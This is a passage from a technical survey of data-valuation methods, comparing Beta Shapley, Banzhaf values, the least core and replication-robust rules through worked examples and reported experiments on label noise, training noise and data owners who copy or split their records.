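Kwon and Zou take t from the beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters. The weights of Beta(α, β) are

w(k) = n × B(k + β − 1, n − k + α) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which mathematicians define by an integral and computers evaluate easily. The average of t is β/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value, a larger α moves the weight towards small coalitions, and as β grows the rule approaches LOO. For a data set of 200 records, Beta(16, 1) gives an average coalition of about 12 others. In the five-record example, Beta(4, 1) gives each copy 0.4, well above B's 0.3, and the scores add up to 1.5.

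Small coalitions are favoured because they have a higher ratio of signal to noise. The signal is a record's average marginal contribution at a given coalition size, which shrinks as coalitions grow because one more record matters less to a model that already has many. The noise is the variation in that average due to which other records happen to be in the data set. For coalitions of j records, counting the one being scored, Kwon and Zou prove that the variance is close to j²ζ/n, where ζ measures how much any one other record affects the contribution. The proof requires j to grow more slowly than the square root of n, and ζ to meet a condition that they check only by simulation.

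They conclude that the ratio should fall as j rises. The formula does not quite prove this, because ζ also depends on j, and a single other record presumably changes the result less in a large coalition. Their simulations support the conclusion better. With 500 artificial records, the ratio generally fell as j rose for both a regression and a classification task. They also flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 200 records and compared the average contributions of the flipped and the correct ones. The gap was wide in small coalitions but disappeared in large ones, and beyond 150 records the two groups' confidence bands overlapped in all four data sets shown.

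The main experiments used 15 classification data sets. From each, Kwon and Zou took 200 records to score and another 200 to measure the utility, with 10% of the labels flipped in both groups. The model was a logistic regression, and the results are averages over 50 repetitions. To find wrong labels, they split the scores into two clusters and flagged every record that scored below the mean of the lower one. They report F1, which penalizes both missed wrong labels and correctly labelled records that were flagged. In a second test, they drew 50 of the 200 scored records, favouring those with high scores and excluding those with negative ones, and trained a model on them.

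| Rule | F1 for wrong labels | Accuracy with 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a single other record | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley value | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| LOO | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | – | 0.722 |

The clearest result is that the rules that favour large coalitions, Beta(1, 4) and LOO, picked worse training records than chance. The advantage of Beta(16, 1) over the Shapley value is smaller and uneven. Beta(16, 1) raised F1 from 0.427 to 0.591 on a fraud-detection data set, but both scored 0.272 on CIFAR-10. Using only coalitions of one other record also made results slightly worse, because a model often fails to train on so little data.

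Beta(16, 1) also did best at finding real labelling errors in CIFAR-100, with an F1 of 0.225 across the ten pairs of classes that are easiest to confuse. When Kwon and Zou added records to a small starting set, highest scores first, Beta(16, 1) gave the fastest rise in accuracy. When they deleted records from the full set, lowest scores first, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better. They attribute this to deletion starting from a large training set, which makes contributions to large coalitions matter.

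### Training that gives a different answer each time

Logistic regression gives the same model every time it trains on the same data, but a neural network does not, so a coalition's accuracy varies slightly between runs. To measure the effect on the scores, Wang and Jia valued CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the training seed and compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for LOO and 0.038 for the Shapley value. In a sample of 20 images, the scores of the five mislabelled ones overlapped heavily with those of the rest.

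One remedy is to train several models on each coalition and average their accuracy, but this multiplies an already large amount of computation. Wang and Jia instead looked for the semivalue that tolerates the most noise. They measure this tolerance by the safety margin, which they define in two steps.

1. A utility function separates records i and j by τ if, at every coalition size, adding i to a coalition that lacks both gives a utility at least τ higher, on average, than adding j.
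2. Treat the utility function as a list of 2ⁿ numbers, one for each coalition. The safety margin is the length of the smallest change to this list that can tie or reverse the order of some pair separated by τ.

The margins they derive are:

- LOO: τ
- Shapley value: τ × (n − 1) / √(sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of 1/C(n − 2, k − 1)), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b records from a
- Banzhaf value: τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), which is the largest of any semivalue

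For five records, the margin is τ for LOO, about 2.4τ for the Shapley value and about 2.8τ for the Banzhaf value. For 1,000 records, the Shapley margin is about 706τ and the Banzhaf margin about 10¹⁵⁰τ. The smallest change in utilities that disturbs a ranking falls mostly on those with the most weight. A LOO score depends on only one coalition besides the full set, and the Shapley value gives very small and very large coalitions far more weight than the ones in between. The Banzhaf value weighs all coalitions equally, so changing the utilities of a few has little effect on the ranking.

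The huge exponent makes the guarantee look stronger than it is. Records i and j tie under the Banzhaf value if the utility of every coalition with i but not j falls by τ/2 and the utility of every coalition with j but not i rises by the same amount. The total change is enormous only because there are so many coalitions. So the guarantee covers noise in each coalition's utility of up to about half the gap between the records, even if all of it pushes in the worst direction. (The length of this change is τ × 2^((n − 3)/2), smaller than the published margin by a factor of √2. The published figures for LOO and the Shapley value are too large by the same factor, so the comparison still holds.) Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known.

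### Using every training run for every record

The Banzhaf value is also cheaper to estimate. It is the average of U(S with i) − U(S) over all coalitions S without i, which equals one average minus another:

Banzhaf value of i = (average utility of coalitions with i) − (average utility of coalitions without i)

In the five-record example, coalitions with A1 have an average utility of 0.75 and those without it 0.6, a difference of 0.15. Wang and Jia estimate the two averages by drawing random coalitions that include each record independently with probability one half. They train one model on each coalition and use every result to score every record, whereas the simple method draws separate coalitions for each record. With sample reuse, the number of training runs needed to bring every score within a given error grows only with the logarithm of n. The simple method needs about n times as many.

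With the Banzhaf value, the rank correlation across the five CIFAR-10 seeds was about 0.856.

Some of that improvement probably comes from the estimator, not the rule. Li and Yu later compared the methods, allowing each one 400,000 training runs on data sets of mostly 1,000 records. With sample reuse, each Banzhaf score uses all 400,000 results. Their estimator for the Shapley value adds records one at a time in random orders, so each run gives the contribution of one record, and each score averages only about 400 contributions. Random variation between runs therefore averages out much better in the Banzhaf scores. Across seeds, the Shapley rankings had correlations between 0.002 and 0.325, and the Banzhaf rankings between 0.562 and 0.966.

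Wang and Jia argued that the Banzhaf value was the only existing data value that allowed efficient sample reuse. Li and Yu then extended sample reuse to all weighted Banzhaf values by using a biased coin to choose the data points in each sample. *One Sample Fits All* (Li, 2024) introduced an estimator that uses one set of runs for every rule of this kind, including the Shapley value and Beta Shapley. The Shapley value would probably look steadier with that estimator, but its safety margin would still be smaller than the Banzhaf value's.

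A stable ranking is not necessarily useful, since sorting records by file name also gives the same order every time. Wang and Jia therefore tested the Banzhaf value on 13 data sets with neural networks. When they trained on records sampled in proportion to their scores, the Banzhaf value gave the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 11 of the 13. The differences were mostly small. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 64.2% with the Banzhaf value, 63.5% with the Shapley value and 60.9% without scores.

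The Banzhaf value's record at finding wrong labels is more mixed. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of records with the lowest scores. The Banzhaf value had the highest F1 on 6 data sets, the Shapley value and Beta(4, 1) on 3 each, and LOO on 1. The average F1 over all 13 data sets is 0.35 for the Shapley value and 0.33 for the Banzhaf value, though Wang and Jia call the Banzhaf value's performance the best overall.

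### When the order changes

Rescaling Shapley values doesn't change their ranking, but methods that drop the efficiency axiom do more than rescale them. Suppose B answers fewer questions and adds 0.17 instead of 0.3 to every coalition.

| Rule | Each copy of A | B | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0 | The copies |
| Banzhaf value | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0 | B |

The two rows are not proportional. The reason can be seen in a formula for the gap between two records' semivalues, which Bubboloni and Moretti (2026) prove in *Comparison games and ranking of players*. A1's score minus B's is a weighted sum, over every coalition T that contains neither record, of the utility of T with A1 minus the utility of T with B. The weight of T is the weight that the rule gives to a single coalition of T's size plus the weight it gives to a single coalition one record larger.

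Eight coalitions can be formed from A2, A3 and D. Two of them, the empty one and {D}, contain no copy, and A1 adds 0.6 − 0.17 = 0.43 more than B to each. The other six already contain a copy, and B adds 0.17 more than A1 to each. The Banzhaf value gives the two coalitions without a copy a quarter of the weight, and 0.43/4 − 0.17 × 3/4 = −0.02, so B ranks higher. The Shapley value gives them a third of the weight, and 0.43/3 − 0.17 × 2/3 = 0.03, so A1 ranks higher. A1 ranks above B whenever those two coalitions hold more than about 28% of the weight.

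Both rules are symmetric and additive, both give D nothing, and both give B exactly what it always adds. These properties don't favour either order, so the choice depends on which training sets matter. An analyst who expects to train on very little data should want a copy of A first, since it is worth 0.6 on its own. If she expects to have a copy of A already, she should want B. Bubboloni and Moretti also show that ranking records by the Banzhaf value is the same as ranking them by the average utility of the coalitions that contain them. Here that average is 0.685 for A1 and 0.695 for B. The Banzhaf order therefore shows which record one would rather have in a training set picked by tossing a coin for every other record, which may not be what the analyst needs to know.

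### Choosing the weights

If the axioms do not choose the weights, perhaps the noise can. Li and Yu replaced the worst-case assumption behind the safety margin with a model of how training noise behaves. In their model each record contributes a random factor to the noise, with one variance when the record is absent, v₀, another when it is present, v₁, and a covariance c between the two. They prove that the semivalue with the least uncertain scores in the worst case is then a weighted Banzhaf value, with

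t = (v₀ − c) / (v₀ + v₁ − 2c)

When the two variances are equal, t is 1/2 and the rule is the ordinary Banzhaf value. If including records makes the results noisier, t falls and smaller coalitions get more weight. They fitted the noise model to real training noise for two data sets of ten records each, and t rounded to 0.53 both times. They describe the model as idealised, and they could fit it only to very small cases.

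On 20 larger data sets, they tried 21 values of t from 0 to 1. The ordinary Banzhaf value (t = 1/2) gave the most consistent ranking on only one data set. The best t was below 1/2 on 16 and above it on three. When they flipped 20% of the labels and tried to find the wrong ones, the best t was 0.05 on 13 of the 20 data sets. With 1,000 records, t = 0.05 means training each model on about 50 of them, so this result agrees with Kwon and Zou's finding that small coalitions expose bad labels. The ordinary Banzhaf value still found wrong labels better than the Shapley value on 18 data sets.

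These figures somewhat overstate how well the weighted values perform, because Li and Yu picked the best t for each data set after seeing the results. Someone with unlabelled errors in her own data could not choose t this way. The t that gave the steadiest ranking was also often a poor guide to the t that found the most errors. On a speech data set called phoneme, the ranking was steadiest at t = 0.85, but t = 0.05 found the most errors.

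Later work has added further criteria for choosing among these values. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, found that when the performance measure changed, the Banzhaf value's rankings moved least on seven of eight data sets and most on the other. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* recommends the Banzhaf value for explaining a prediction by a handful of training examples, because it gives most records a score close to zero, while the Shapley value gives sizeable scores even to records far from the test case.

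*Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which values the sources of data used to teach language models human preferences, points out that switching to another semivalue takes no new training runs, only new weights on the same marginal contributions. An engineer can therefore compute several semivalues from the runs she already has and check whether she would delete the same records under each. If not, she has to decide which coalition sizes resemble the training sets she will use.

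### Payment without a fixed total

The arguments for dropping efficiency don't apply when there is money to divide. If the analyst who paid $900 for the five-record model uses Banzhaf values, each copy's owner gets $150 and B's owner gets $300, which leaves $150 unassigned. Banzhaf payments can also exceed the money available. If any two of three records are enough to earn the whole $900, each record makes the difference in two of the four coalitions it could join, so each owner is due $450, for a total of $1,350.

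The usual remedy, according to *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, is to scale the scores so that they add up to the right total. In the five-record example, this multiplies every score by 0.9/0.75. Each copy's owner then gets $180 and B's owner gets $360, although B adds exactly $300 to every coalition. Scaling also destroys additivity. If the market computes payments separately for the six questions the copies answer and the three B answers, each copy's owner gets $200 and B's owner gets $300. If it computes payments for all the questions together, the copies' owners lose $60 in total to B's owner, even though the data are the same.

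An experiment in the same paper favours the Banzhaf value. It adds training points with random labels to one corner of a small artificial data set and scores every point for a classifier that uses the five nearest neighbours. The Banzhaf values of the added points are all zero, and the original points keep their scores. Under the Shapley value, the added points receive some value, because even a distant point can be a nearest neighbour in a tiny coalition, and the original points lose more than 25% of their combined value. A market that paid by Shapley value would therefore move money from honest sellers to sellers of randomly labelled points. The honest sellers might well prefer the Banzhaf value, even though it sometimes leaves part of the budget unspent.

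But they cannot combine that protection with additivity and values that always sum to the utility gained from the full dataset. *Beta Shapley* includes a proposition that two semivalues with the same sum for every utility function are identical. The Shapley value is therefore the only semivalue whose values always sum to that gain.

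## The least core

The least core keeps efficiency but gives up additivity, whereas semivalues keep additivity and, except for the Shapley value, give up efficiency. Giving up additivity is not enough to determine the least core, although Wang and Jia describe it as the result of relaxing linearity. An equal split among the records that are not null players also keeps the other three properties. The least core comes from adding a requirement, stability, which concerns groups of owners.

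### Payments that no group would refuse

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You’ll Love the Core*, proposed it for data valuation. They start from the fact that people who sell data can decline to sell. If a group of owners S receives less in total than U(S), the utility of its records on their own, the group would do better to leave and sell a model trained on those records. Write x(S) for the total score of the records in S. A set of scores is stable if

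x(N) = U(N), and x(S) ≥ U(S) for every coalition S

The stable sets of scores form the core, an idea that economists trace to Francis Edgeworth's work on markets in 1881.

Suppose there are three records, and a coalition of them is worth 1 if it contains record 1 and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Records 1 and 2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
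| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Core | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Record 1 adds 1 unless it arrives first, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Record 2 adds 1 only in the order 1, 2, 3, so its value is 1/6, and record 3 has the same value. Records 1 and 2 are worth 1 together without record 3, but their Shapley values sum to 1/6 less than that. In the core, their values must sum to 1, which leaves 0 for record 3. Records 1 and 3 are also worth 1 together, so record 2 gets 0 too.

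By the same reasoning, record i can get at most its leave-one-out (LOO) score in the core, because the owners of all the other records must get at least U(N without i). The core therefore has LOO's weakness with replaceable data. It pays the owners of records 2 and 3 nothing, although the model is worthless if both of them leave, because the stability condition considers only what a group could earn by itself and not the value lost if it withdrew.

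### When some group must fall short

In the five-record example the core is empty. Each owner of a copy could earn 0.6 alone, and three shares of 0.6 exceed the total of 0.9. Real training sets usually have this problem because extra data adds less and less. Suppose 1,000 patients raise a model's accuracy 20 points above guessing, and either half alone would raise it 19 points. The two halves would need 38 points, but there are only 20 to share.

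The least core, which Maschler, Peleg and Shapley introduced in 1979, makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. It is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves:

minimise e, subject to

x(N) = U(N)

x(S) + e ≥ U(S) for every coalition S

With the two halves of the patients, the shortfall e is at least 9 points. This makes the guarantee weak, because any group whose data is worth less than 9 points on its own could be assigned zero value without violating a constraint.

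More than one set of scores can achieve the smallest e. Yan and Procaccia choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is the most equal, and call the result the egalitarian least core.

For the five records, let each copy of A get a and let D get 0, which leaves 0.9 − 3a for B. The owner of one copy could earn 0.6 alone, so she falls short by 0.6 − a. She and B's owner could earn 0.9 together but get only 0.9 − 2a, so they fall short by 2a. The larger of these two shortfalls is smallest when they are equal, at a = 0.2. The scores are then 0.2 for each copy, 0.3 for B and 0 for D, the same as the Shapley values. No other scores keep every shortfall to 0.4 or less, so no tie-break is needed. In the $900 market, each owner of a copy gets $400 less than she could earn alone.

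### Two applications and one total

Now suppose the three records serve two applications, each worth 1. The first needs records 1 and 2 together. The second is the three-record example above.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Application two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two payments | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both applications scored as one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

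When the market scores both applications as one, records 1 and 2 can earn the whole 2 together, so record 3 gets nothing. Records 1 and 3 can earn 1, so record 1 must get at least 1. The core contains every split of the 2 between records 1 and 2 that gives record 1 at least 1, and the most equal of these is (1, 1, 0). The bookkeeping decision to score the applications together instead of separately therefore moves 0.5 from the owner of record 1 to the owner of record 2.

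The payment (1.5, 0.5, 0) is also in the core of the combined game, so the failure here comes from the tie-break. Yan and Procaccia point out a general fact behind this. If one payment leaves no group more than e₁ short in one game, and another leaves no group more than e₂ short in a second game, the sum of the two payments leaves no group more than e₁ + e₂ short in the combined game.

In other examples, the least core violates strong monotonicity under any tie-break, as Young's theorem predicts. Suppose application three has value 1 with at least two of the three records and 0 otherwise. Its core is empty, and its least core contains only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If we add application one, to which record 3 contributes nothing, the core of the combined game contains only (1, 1, 0). Record 3's payment drops from 1/3 to 0, although its contribution to every coalition is unchanged.

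Yan and Procaccia reply that additivity is unnecessary because one can define the utility on the whole test set and never add games together. This argument holds for a ranking on a single test, but not for a hospital that earns money from several uses of the same records.

They also cite behavioural experiments in which the core predicted how people in markets divide money better than the Shapley value did. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, mention a later study in which people's behaviour violated both additivity and the null-player property. These studies are stronger evidence about which payments people will accept than about which payments measure a record's contribution, since the null-player property is the one few critics of the Shapley value dispute.

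### The properties that remain

Yan and Procaccia claim that the egalitarian least core satisfies all the Shapley axioms except linearity. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) repeat the claim in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*. The claim is correct, though neither paper proves it in its main argument.

- Efficiency is one of the constraints.
- Symmetry: if two records are interchangeable, swapping their scores gives another solution with the same e. If the scores differed, the average of the two solutions would also be a solution and would have a smaller sum of squares. The tie-break is essential, because the core of application one also contains (1, 0, 0), which treats the interchangeable records 1 and 2 differently.
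- Null player, when the core is not empty: record D must get at least 0, and the other records must get at least the whole total, so D gets exactly 0.
- Null player, when the core is empty: suppose D got a positive score, and share it among the other records. Every group would then be less than e short, including the groups that contain D, since D adds nothing to what they could earn. That contradicts e being the smallest possible. If D's score were negative, raising it to 0 at the others' expense would lead to the same contradiction.

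Yan and Procaccia wrongly claim that the Shapley value coincides with the egalitarian core in convex games, in which a record's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) correctly state in *Seeing Through Distractions* that the core contains the Shapley value in such games. For example, if record 1 is worth 0.5 alone, record 2 is worth nothing alone, and the two are worth 1 together, the Shapley value is (0.75, 0.25), while the egalitarian core gives (0.5, 0.5).

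The tie-break can hide differences between records. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) constructs a game with six players. Four are useful and add 6, 8, 12 and 14. The other two add 5 each, but if either is present, the four useful players lose a bonus of 60 that they would otherwise earn together.

| Rule | Four useful players | Each harmful player |
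|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3 |
| Egalitarian least core | 17.5 each | −10 |
| Nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10 |

The nucleolus, another way to choose a single solution, minimizes the worst shortfall, then the second worst, and so on. Both versions of the least core give the harmful players negative scores, whereas the Shapley value does not because the harm occurs in only a few coalitions. But the egalitarian version gives all four useful players the same score, so an engineer could not use it to choose among them.

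### Solving it from a sample

The linear program has one constraint for each coalition, so an exact solution needs as many training runs as the exact Shapley value. Yan and Procaccia sample coalitions and solve the program with only their constraints. They prove that, for n records, a number of samples proportional to n/δ², plus a term for the confidence level, is enough to satisfy all but a share δ of the full set of constraints. For 1,000 records and δ = 5%, n/δ² is 400,000, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. They also prove that no algorithm of this kind can approximate the nucleolus without an exponential number of samples in the worst case.

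The theorem limits how many groups fall short, but Kera and colleagues note that it does not limit how far the scores are from the exact ones. Sampling can also break the properties above. If the sample includes a successful coalition with A1 but none with only A2, the two copies can get different scores. Wang, Yang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Cooperative Game Theory-Based Data Valuation via Data Utility Learning*, trained a small network on the sampled utilities to predict the rest. On 15 records, few enough to compute the exact answers, this reduced the errors of both the least-core and the Shapley estimates.

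### Comparisons with the Shapley value

Yan and Procaccia ranked training records by the least core and by the Shapley value, then deleted the records 5% at a time and retrained the model. They used 200 artificial records and 600 photographs of dogs and fish, and allowed each method between 5,000 and 50,000 training runs. Deleting the records ranked highest by the least core hurt the model more than deleting those ranked highest by the Shapley value. The difference was clear on the artificial data and slight on the photographs. The usual Shapley algorithm would have needed 2.17 million runs to converge on the artificial data, so the experiment shows how the two methods perform with few training runs more than how the rules themselves compare.

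Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated the experiments. The least core was again better at finding the most valuable records, though its margin on the photographs was about 0.5% in accuracy, which they call inconclusive. In everything else it was similar or worse. When they flipped labels in a set of emails, the Shapley value detected about 50% more of the flipped labels than the least core did. They also found that the original code forced all scores to be non-negative, a constraint the original paper does not mention, so a record that damages the model could score no lower than one that has no effect.

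Gemp and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a faster algorithm, 50,000 evaluations per method and, again, non-negative scores. They deleted only the top-ranked records. On Boston Housing, a set of house prices, and on a set of medical records about diabetes, deleting the least core's choices hurt the model more than deleting the Shapley value's. Deleting the Shapley value's choices did more damage on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to rate 20 language models from 1,000 human judgements of which of two models gave the better answer. Gemp and colleagues leave open what makes one rule better for a given data set.

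Kera and colleagues tested an approximation to the nucleolus, instead of the most equal solution, on Yan and Procaccia's two data sets. They averaged accuracy as the top 35% of records were deleted. On the artificial data, this average was 3.2 to 4.6 points lower with their scores than with Shapley scores, which means their method was better at finding important records. On the photographs, it was 0.3 to 0.6 points lower. When they deleted the lowest-ranked records, their method kept accuracy higher by less than 0.8 points in every test, and sometimes the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Across all four papers, the evidence for the least core comes mostly from finding the best records, and the largest gains are on artificial data.

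### Who can walk away

The least core was originally proposed to stop groups from leaving, not to improve rankings. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado question whether groups leaving matters in machine learning. A photograph can't choose to leave a training set, and 500 patients who have never met are unlikely to withdraw together and sell a rival model. The two authors also see a practical problem with payment, because most scores are close to zero and a second run of the valuation can reorder many records.

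The objection is much weaker when each player is an owner with a large data set, such as one of the 22 health centres that Ghorbani and Zou scored. A few hospitals can talk to each other, and any of them may have another buyer. The exact calculation is also possible with so few players, since ten hospitals have only 1,024 coalitions. Gemp and colleagues compare core payments to the prices in auctions of bundled goods, and interpret the payments as what a buyer must pay to keep the data available. That interpretation requires U(S) to be the money that the group could earn elsewhere, and a test score is at best a substitute for it.

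Harris and colleagues use the least core to divide payment among creators whose work a language model reads while answering a question, such as the owners of web pages it finds in a search. The payment is for use rather than training, but the owners can plausibly refuse access. In their experiments, a group of documents is worth 1 if the model can answer the question from those documents alone, and 0 otherwise. The core is then empty unless some document belongs to every successful group. If two separate groups can each supply the answer, the core requires that each receive 1, but only 1 is available in total, so the least core leaves each group 0.5 short.

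The same language model also grades whether its answers are correct, and a few misjudgements can change the payments a lot. Suppose there are 32 documents and the first 16 are all necessary and sufficient, so their owners should share everything. If the grading also wrongly accepts the other 16 as a complete set, it is wrong about roughly one group in 65,000. Yet the worst shortfall rises from 0 to 0.5, and the owners of the useless documents get half the money. (The printed formula for this example has "and" where it needs "or".)

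To save computation, Harris and colleagues solve the program for a few groups, search for a group whose members get less total credit than the group's value, add that group and repeat. With a random search, this matched Yan and Procaccia's sampling method with 3 to 17 times fewer calls to the language model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require web research, 1% of the groups they checked still fell short by about 0.64 or more out of a total of 1.

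The search method also changed which documents received credit. Yan and Procaccia's sampling gave some credit to 72% of the irrelevant documents, because they often appeared in successful groups alongside useful ones. When a language model proposed the groups that had received too little credit, that figure fell to 2% or less, but up to 47% of the documents containing the full answer received no credit. Their owners would have good reason to withdraw, which the least core is supposed to prevent.

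## Data owners who copy or split their records

An owner who is unhappy with her share can withdraw her data or submit more, most easily by copying what she already has.

Suppose two people each own the same photograph, and any model trained on at least one copy of it has a utility of 0.6. The Shapley value gives each owner 0.3. If one of them submits the photograph again under a second name, three identical records split the 0.6, so she gets 0.4 and the other owner gets 0.2. With two extra copies, she holds three of the four records and gets 0.45. The utility stays at 0.6, so her gain comes entirely from the other owner's share.

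*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes the same problem in a market for features, which are columns of data such as daily weather readings. Sellers can copy their own data, but buyers cannot copy and resell it because they receive only predictions.

### Why the Shapley value rewards copying

Symmetry and efficiency, two properties that recommend the Shapley value for dividing money, are enough to make copying profitable here. The three photographs are interchangeable in every coalition, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency makes the scores add up to 0.6, so each photograph gets 0.2 and the copying owner, who holds two, gets 0.4. Additivity and the null-player property are not needed, so every other efficient and symmetric rule, including the egalitarian least core, pays that owner the same amount.

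Copying a record raises its owner's payment only when someone else owns a substitute. In the five-record example, the owner of B gains nothing by submitting B twice, because the two copies split the 0.3 that B earned alone. If the owner of A1 submitted it twice, she would hold two of four copies and raise her payment from 0.2 to 0.3.

None of the Shapley properties stated earlier compares payments before and after someone adds a record. Agarwal and colleagues propose one that does, called robustness to replication. A rule is robust if an original and its copies together earn no more than the original earned alone, plus a small allowance ε. The photographs example shows that no efficient and symmetric rule can meet this condition when ε is small. To meet it, a market must give up efficiency or symmetry, or change the utility function so that copies are no longer interchangeable.

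### Rules that leave money unpaid

To counter copying, Agarwal and colleagues reduce a feature's Shapley value when it resembles other features on sale. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, point out that this gives up efficiency, since part of the revenue goes to nobody. They add that the market is still open to spiteful sellers, who will accept a loss to hurt a competitor.

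A simple penalty illustrates both points. Suppose a record's payment halves for every other identical record on sale. The two photograph owners then get 0.15 each instead of 0.3, although neither has cheated. If one of them adds a copy, each of the three records gets 0.2 halved twice, or 0.05. She collects 0.1 for her two records, 0.05 less than before, while the other owner loses 0.1.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out which semivalues resist copying. They assume the game is submodular, meaning that a record never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller coalition inside it. They also assume a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original or another copy.

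Under these assumptions, only the first of an owner's copies to arrive can add anything. Having more copies tends to make the first one arrive earlier, when it adds more. In their example, a record adds 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to a coalition of one other record, and 1 to a coalition of two. The Shapley value weights the three sizes equally, so the record scores 2. If the owner adds a copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and her total rises to 7/3. Han and colleagues prove that her total never falls as she adds copies, that the first added copy brings the largest gain, and that the total approaches the utility of her record alone, which is 0.6 for the photograph.

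The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, so each extra copy halves the share of coalitions in which a given copy is the only one. If an owner adds one copy, her two records each earn half as much, so her total stays the same. If she adds two, her three records each earn a quarter as much, so she loses a quarter of her payment. Leave-one-out scores drop to zero after a single copy.

Their general theorem is that a semivalue resists copying in every game of this kind if and only if, for any number of copies and any size p, copying does not increase the combined weight that the owner's total puts on coalitions of at most p of other people's records.

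They use the theorem to build the Robust Shapley value. It multiplies the Shapley weight of each coalition S that has fewer than ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ members by

⌈(n − 1)/2⌉! × ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋! / (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!)

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The other weights stay as they were. In effect, a small coalition gets only the weight of a medium-sized one. With five records, each coalition of fewer than two others gets a weight of 1/30, the same as a coalition of two.

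For the two photograph owners, the rules pay as follows. The copying owner's total comes first in each cell.

| Rule | No extra copy | One extra copy | Two extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.15 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.15 | 0.225 and 0.075 |
| Robust Shapley value | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.15 and 0.05 |
| LOO | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

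The Robust Shapley value keeps symmetry, additivity and the null-player property but gives up efficiency. As a result, honest owners of unusual records also receive less. In the five-record example, each copy of A gets 0.08 and B gets 0.23, although B adds 0.3 to every coalition. The rule leaves nearly half of the 0.9 total unassigned.

The theorem ensures that an owner cannot profit by copying her data, but her copies can still reduce other owners' payments. Under the Banzhaf value, her first extra copy leaves her own payment unchanged and halves the other owner's. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) raises the related problem of "pure infringers", who have no data of their own and copy other people's. If only one person owns the photograph, she gets 0.6 under any of these rules. Once an infringer submits a copy, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values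 pay each of them 0.3, while LOO pays neither.

A copier may also add a little noise to her copies so that nobody recognises them. Han and colleagues show that she gains little from this over exact copying. If each altered copy adds at most ε to the value of a coalition that already has another copy, then k altered copies bring her at most (k + 1) × ε more than k exact ones.

The assumption that exact copies add nothing is less safe, because some learning algorithms count a repeated record twice. In the earlier example of predicting a mean from the values 1, 1 and 4, adding the second 1 to the other two values raises the utility from 3.75 to 4. That game is not submodular either, because the 4 adds more to larger coalitions.

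### Changing the utility function

Falconer and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change how a coalition's utility is calculated. The buyer's model in their market needs a value for every feature, so calculating the utility of a coalition means filling in the missing features. Earlier markets average over the values that the missing features are likely to have, given the ones that are present. A copy then earns credit because it helps fill in the feature it duplicates. Falconer and colleagues instead average as if someone had set the present features by hand, using a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causation. A copy set by hand gives no information about the original, so it earns no credit for filling it in.

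They prove that the resulting payments are robust to replication for regression models that are linear in their coefficients. Because the payments are still efficient and symmetric, the new utility function must somehow distinguish a copy from the original. Otherwise, the argument about the three photographs would apply again. Lee and colleagues note that such a utility function is not always available. Falconer and colleagues also describe an earlier market that resists copying, but every seller in it must have a prediction problem of its own.

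### Shell companies

Many proposals treat each owner's whole dataset as one player. An owner with a large dataset can then raise her share by dividing her records among several companies, which Lee and colleagues call a shell company attack.

Suppose two hospitals have 2,000 patient records each. Models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 records beat guessing by 8, 12, 14 and 15 percentage points. With each hospital as one player, the Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 points. Now one hospital moves half its records to a subsidiary. The other hospital adds 12 points if it arrives first, 6 if it arrives between the two halves, and 3 if it arrives last. Its score, the average of these, falls to 7, and the two halves together score 8. If the other hospital then splits as well, both are back at 7.5, so each hospital scores higher by splitting whether or not the other does.

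Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises an owner's expected total whenever the records are random draws from one source and

Ū(s + 3) − 3Ū(s + 2) + 3Ū(s + 1) − Ū(s) > 0

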